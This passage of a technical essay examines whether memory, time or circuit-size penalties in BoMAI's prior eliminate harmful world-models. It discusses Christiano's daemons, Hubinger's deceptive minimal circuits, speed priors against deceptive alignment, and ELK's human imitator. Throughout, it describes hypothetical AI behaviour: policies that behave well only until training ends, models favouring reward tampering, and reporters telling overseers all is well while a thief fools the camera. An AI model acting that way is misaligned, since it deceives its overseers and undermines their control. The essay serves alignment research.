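A harsh memory penalty supports the second argument to some extent, because it makes BoMAI first learn whatever improves its predictions most per memory cell. Suppose a model that knows nothing about the door loses 100 bits each time the operator leaves early. A cell that records that the door has opened would then offset its penalty after 11 early departures, while a detailed model of the outside world could take millions of episodes to offset its own.

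But this lesson does not distinguish between the two reward models. As long as nobody tampers with the computer, the stored-reward model also predicts zeros for the steps after the door opens, so it fits every early departure as well as the entered-reward model does. The stored-reward model still predicts that later tampering would raise the stored numbers.

Dai objected to the first argument. He wrote that if alien superintelligences could control BoMAI before it became safe, it would be misleading to say that everything was conspiring to make it safe. Cohen agreed that it would be misleading in that case, but he did not think the superintelligences would control BoMAI. The theorem allows any finite number of harmful episodes, and another commenter noted that the argument assumes nothing disastrous happens before BoMAI becomes safe. Dai thought BoMAI needed either a guarantee for every episode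 or a limit on the total harm.

He also asked how long BoMAI would take to become benign, and whether that time was exponential in anything. Cohen replied that he had not yet thought this through very carefully. For a fixed gain per episode g, the delay bΔ/g grows only linearly in b and in Δ. But g can be arbitrarily small, and it is zero while a harmful model makes no mistakes, so this formula does not bound the delay.

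As β shrinks, a harmful model can also make more mistakes before it falls behind μ. At b = 1,007, a model that uses a million fewer cells than μ starts about a billion bits ahead, if their programs are equally long. If it made one false prediction per episode and lost one bit each time, it could stay ahead of μ for a billion episodes. At b = 10, it could stay ahead for 10 million episodes.

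## Do penalties on time or circuit size do better?

A memory penalty can't remove a harmful model that needs no extra memory. A simulated civilization that plans between episodes may use no extra space on the bounded tape, but it takes an enormous number of computation steps, so penalizing a different resource might remove it. The main alternatives are computing time, which BoMAI's prior penalized in 2019, and circuit size.

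### The smallest circuit for a task

A Boolean circuit is a network of simple gates, such as AND, OR and NOT, with no loops, so each gate computes one bit only once. A calculation that a program repeats a million times needs a million copies of the same gates, so penalizing gates also penalizes time. The penalty counts every gate, even if a short program could generate the circuit.

Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem, such as predicting a person's behavior, can be a "daemon". A daemon is an agent that predicts well because doing so serves its own aims, and it may stop predicting well when conditions change. Christiano was fairly sure daemons are a real problem for the universal prior, which ignores computing time, but suspected that selecting purely for efficiency would get rid of them.

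His reason was that the agent's deliberation is wasted effort. Suppose a circuit computes

output = (G AND P) OR (NOT G AND Q),

where P is an honest prediction, Q is the output that would serve the agent, and G is the agent's decision, with 1 meaning "predict honestly". Say that G takes 1,000 gates, P takes 50,000, Q takes 3,000 and combining them takes 4, for a total of 54,004. If G is 1 for every input in the task, a circuit that simply outputs P does just as well with 50,000 gates, and it contains no decision that could go the other way.

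Christiano raised the idea again in the 2019 discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. If the prior penalized circuit size, a model might as well have everything that doesn't depend on the input built in. A simulated civilization would evolve and discover its prediction method in the same way every time, so the smallest circuit could contain the method without the civilization. The civilization's short description, its main advantage under the universal prior, would no longer help it. Cohen was reassured that someone else had thought of using speed against such agents. Christiano still considered it an open question whether penalizing circuit size avoids every problem of this kind.

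The shortcut requires some wire in the circuit to carry P. But the agent's reasoning could be so tangled with the prediction that no such wire exists, and in an extreme case it could be cryptographically obfuscated. No efficient procedure could then turn the circuit into a smaller one that solves the same problem. A smaller circuit might still exist, but Christiano pointed out that the lack of an efficient procedure for finding it rules out most of the obvious ways to prove that it exists.

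### What a simulated agent knows

Christiano also pointed Cohen to a post by Jessica Taylor, probably *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* Taylor imagines an agent that wants to send a rocket to Neptune. It can think about rockets directly or simulate an alien civilization and ask it for a design. The aliens might supply a rocket that reaches Neptune but carries robots that work for them. Taylor found it odd that asking them could ever help, since the agent computes all their thoughts itself.

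In her toy model, a rocket design is a string of bits. It works if a hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably, turns it into a string that begins with 100 zeros. It is treacherous if its own first bit is 1. Finding a working design by trial and error takes about 2^100 attempts, but checking one takes a single calculation. The aliens know two working designs, one treacherous and one harmless, and they reveal only the treacherous one. The agent checks it and uses it, because it cares more about reaching Neptune than about avoiding treachery. If the agent could use every fact the aliens know, it would ignore their message and choose the harmless design.

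A search for the smallest circuit covers every possible way of using those facts, so it would find a circuit with no aliens inside that outputs a working design. But the harmless rocket takes about as many gates as the other design, so a penalty on circuit size doesn't favor it.

BoMAI has the same problem with the stored-reward model, which is dangerous even though it contains no scheming agent. A penalty on circuit size does little to separate this model from the entered-reward model, because a gate, like a computation step, counts the same whether the model needs its result before or after the door opens.

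In *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti daemon immune system*, Taylor took back part of her conclusion. She now thought that agents probably can't always use everything their parts know, so even a maximally efficient agent would have daemons and spend resources controlling them, much as whales need defenses against cancer. An agent might need these defenses at every level, as when nations guard against cities and cities against individuals. If each of 20 nested levels added 10% to the resources needed for everything inside it, the agent would need 1.1^20, or about 6.7, times the original resources.

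One difficulty with any resource penalty is that it also penalizes defenses against daemons. As long as no daemon misbehaves, a model without these defenses predicts just as well and receives a smaller penalty.

### When the smallest circuit has to learn

Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, gave a conditional answer to Christiano's question in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). He assumed that:

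1. For some set of tasks, the smallest circuit that reaches a given average reward first searches for a good policy, using some kind of machine learning, and then runs it. The tasks might each supply some training data and ask for an image to be classified accordingly.
2. On at least one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy.

He then merged the tasks into one, which begins in one of the original tasks at random and stays there. A circuit's expected reward on the merged task is its average reward over the original tasks, so the smallest circuit is the same as before. When the merged task begins in the bad case, that circuit finds and runs a deceptive policy.

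A commenter noticed that the proof would work for any property in place of "deceptive". It also doesn't use the assumption that the circuit performs a search. It shows that a set of tasks with a deceptive smallest circuit exists exactly when a single such task exists. The interesting claim is therefore in the assumptions. Hubinger more or less agreed, saying that the detail about search was there to make them plausible.

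Another commenter doubted them. People use machine learning because they can't write down a program that recognizes images, but if they had such a program, running it would be faster than learning it. The smallest circuit should therefore contain the finished policies without the search that finds them, for the same reason that it leaves out an agent's deliberation.

Hubinger replied that this makes the circuit too large when there are enough tasks. If a general learning algorithm takes a billion gates and each built-in policy takes 10,000, the learning algorithm is smaller once there are more than 100,000 tasks. His example was finding the minimum of an arbitrary convex function, where it is hard to see how anything could do much better than a method like gradient descent, which repeatedly steps downhill. The commenter accepted that a giant lookup table would lose if there were infinitely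 many inputs, but still expected a collection of good heuristics to beat learning.

Hubinger's argument seems stronger when the data arrive only at run time, because nobody can build in answers that depend on them. BoMAI's world-models may face this situation, since operators can bring new problems into the room in every episode.

If the smallest circuit does have to learn, the penalty on its size doesn't apply to the policy it finds. Its search may favor simple policies, or whichever are easiest to find, rather than small circuits. Hubinger called the missing step "forwarding the guarantee". The same gap exists in BoMAI under any of the penalties, because the prior ranks world-models, not the predictors they train for their own use. A memory penalty limits the size of such a predictor, which has to fit on the bounded tape during an episode, but doesn't select for harmless ones.

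Christiano later found Hubinger's argument a reasonably convincing answer to his question, but he did not give up on penalizing computation. His proposal assumes that a penalized search is safe and as effective as an unsafe one. A person who understood why it was safe would trust an inner model's forecast more if the inner search had used the same penalty. If that person scored the forecasts, the outer model would learn to search safely too. Christiano was unsure whether this would work at every level. The proposal would not help BoMAI as designed, because the posterior depends only on how well a world-model predicts, and nobody evaluates how it arrived at its predictions.

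### Speed priors and deception

A program that behaves well only during training has to keep checking whether training is over. Hubinger described the hope that a strong penalty on time would disfavor such programs because this check takes time, but then argued that a circuit that has to learn could defeat the penalty.

How harsh the penalty must be depends on how much extra time the harmful program takes. As with memory, the penalty has to outweigh the s bits of description that the harmful model saves. If the benign model takes T steps per episode, the harmful one takes a fraction f more and each step costs b bits, the benign model leads when

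b > s / (fT).

The benign model's penalty, bT, then has to exceed s/f bits. If the harmful model saves 290 bits and takes twice as long, that threshold is only 290 bits. If the benign model takes 10^15 steps and the harmful one adds a check of 100 steps, the threshold is 2.9 × 10^15 bits. Gaining 10 bits per episode over a crude rival, the benign model would need 290 trillion episodes to make up a penalty that large. A time penalty therefore works well against a harmful model that simulates a civilization throughout, but poorly against one that only looks up whether the moment has come.

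Several writers discussed the idea in 2022, mostly with trained neural networks in mind. *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!* argued for penalizing the computation a program uses during training. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* argued that a well-tuned mixture of speed and simplicity would largely prevent deception that comes from the prior itself. A network might also become deceptive by picking up a wrong goal early in training, before it understands its situation, which depends on how training unfolds. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger thought a bias towards speed would favor aligned models but was unlikely to be competitive.

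These were arguments rather than experiments. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a review from that December, warned that many of them lacked anything close to a formal proof, and that it was unclear how well they applied to neural networks. Hubinger later wrote that he had once hoped a circuit prior would rule out deception but no longer thought it would, and that he expected more from experiments. A critic objected that none of these priors describe deep learning, because training adjusts the parameters of a network whose structure, size and running time are fixed. That objection doesn't apply to BoMAI, which chooses among Turing machines of every size.

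### Translating or imitating

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded, considered a penalty on computing time for a related problem in its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose an AI predicts what a security camera will show, and people train a second program, the reporter, to answer questions about what is really happening. The reporter could be a direct translator, which reads the answer from the predictor's internal state, or a human imitator, which works out what a person watching the video would say. The two give the same answers wherever people can tell what happened. They differ when a thief has fooled the camera, because the imitator then reports that all is well.

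As with the stored-reward and entered-reward models, the evidence can't distinguish between the two programs, so the choice depends on the prior. Christiano and his coauthors were optimistic about penalizing computation. The imitator has to reproduce a person's reasoning about the video, while the translator may only have to look up a fact the predictor has already computed.

But the penalty favors the imitator if translating is harder than imitating. The predictor might represent the room as a huge number of particles, with no single place that records whether the diamond is still there. If working out whether it is there takes a billion steps and guessing a person's answer takes a million, the imitator needs only a thousandth as many steps.

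Hubinger was more skeptical than the report, mainly because he doubted that speed priors give reasonable results in general. He thought a prior has to favor good models over bad ones, be possible to implement competitively, and select models that generalize well. A penalty on time can easily select models that generalize poorly, because retrieving memorized answers is fast.

### How the three penalties compare

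The formula for time also works for gates and cells if T is the amount of that resource the benign model uses. The penalty's effect depends on how much more the harmful model needs, as a proportion of T. A civilization that thinks between episodes needs far more time than a direct predictor but perhaps no extra cells. The stored-reward model needs hardly any extra time but may need many extra cells. Penalizing both time and cells would cover both cases, though a crude forecast made from the operator's state of mind might need little more of either.

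A penalty on circuit size counts more heavily against precomputed answers than a penalty on time does. A machine with a table of a million random bits in its rules can look up any one of them in about 20 steps, while a circuit typically needs tens of thousands of gates to hold the table.

A circuit takes inputs of a fixed length, but BoMAI's history keeps growing. BoMAI could run the same circuit once per episode and pass a record of the world from each run to the next, but the record could never grow. If the effects of earlier episodes keep accumulating in the outside world, no fixed circuit stays accurate, so the candidate models don't include the true one. The 2019 time penalty avoided this problem because it applied to steps per episode rather than total steps.

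Even if a fixed circuit were enough, its prior probability would be very low. A prior that gives equal probability to circuits of the same size must penalize a circuit of s gates by roughly log₂ s bits per gate, because there are so many circuits of that size. For 10^15 gates, the penalty is about 50 bits per gate, or 5 × 10^16 bits in total. If the true model gained 10 bits per episode on a small rival, it would need about 5 × 10^15 episodes to overtake it.

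| | Time | Circuit size | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does precomputation escape the penalty? | Yes in spring 2019; largely no once the prior also counted states | The work does, but the stored results need gates | Work between episodes does, but the results need cells or states |
| Does a general reasoner pay more than a special-purpose predictor? | Yes, for every extra step | Yes, unless the task requires learning from new data | Only for extra cells or states, and it may need none |
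| Does the true model stay affordable? | No, if exact physics takes exponentially many steps | No, and it may not be on the list | More nearly, but an exact model of the room is still very large |
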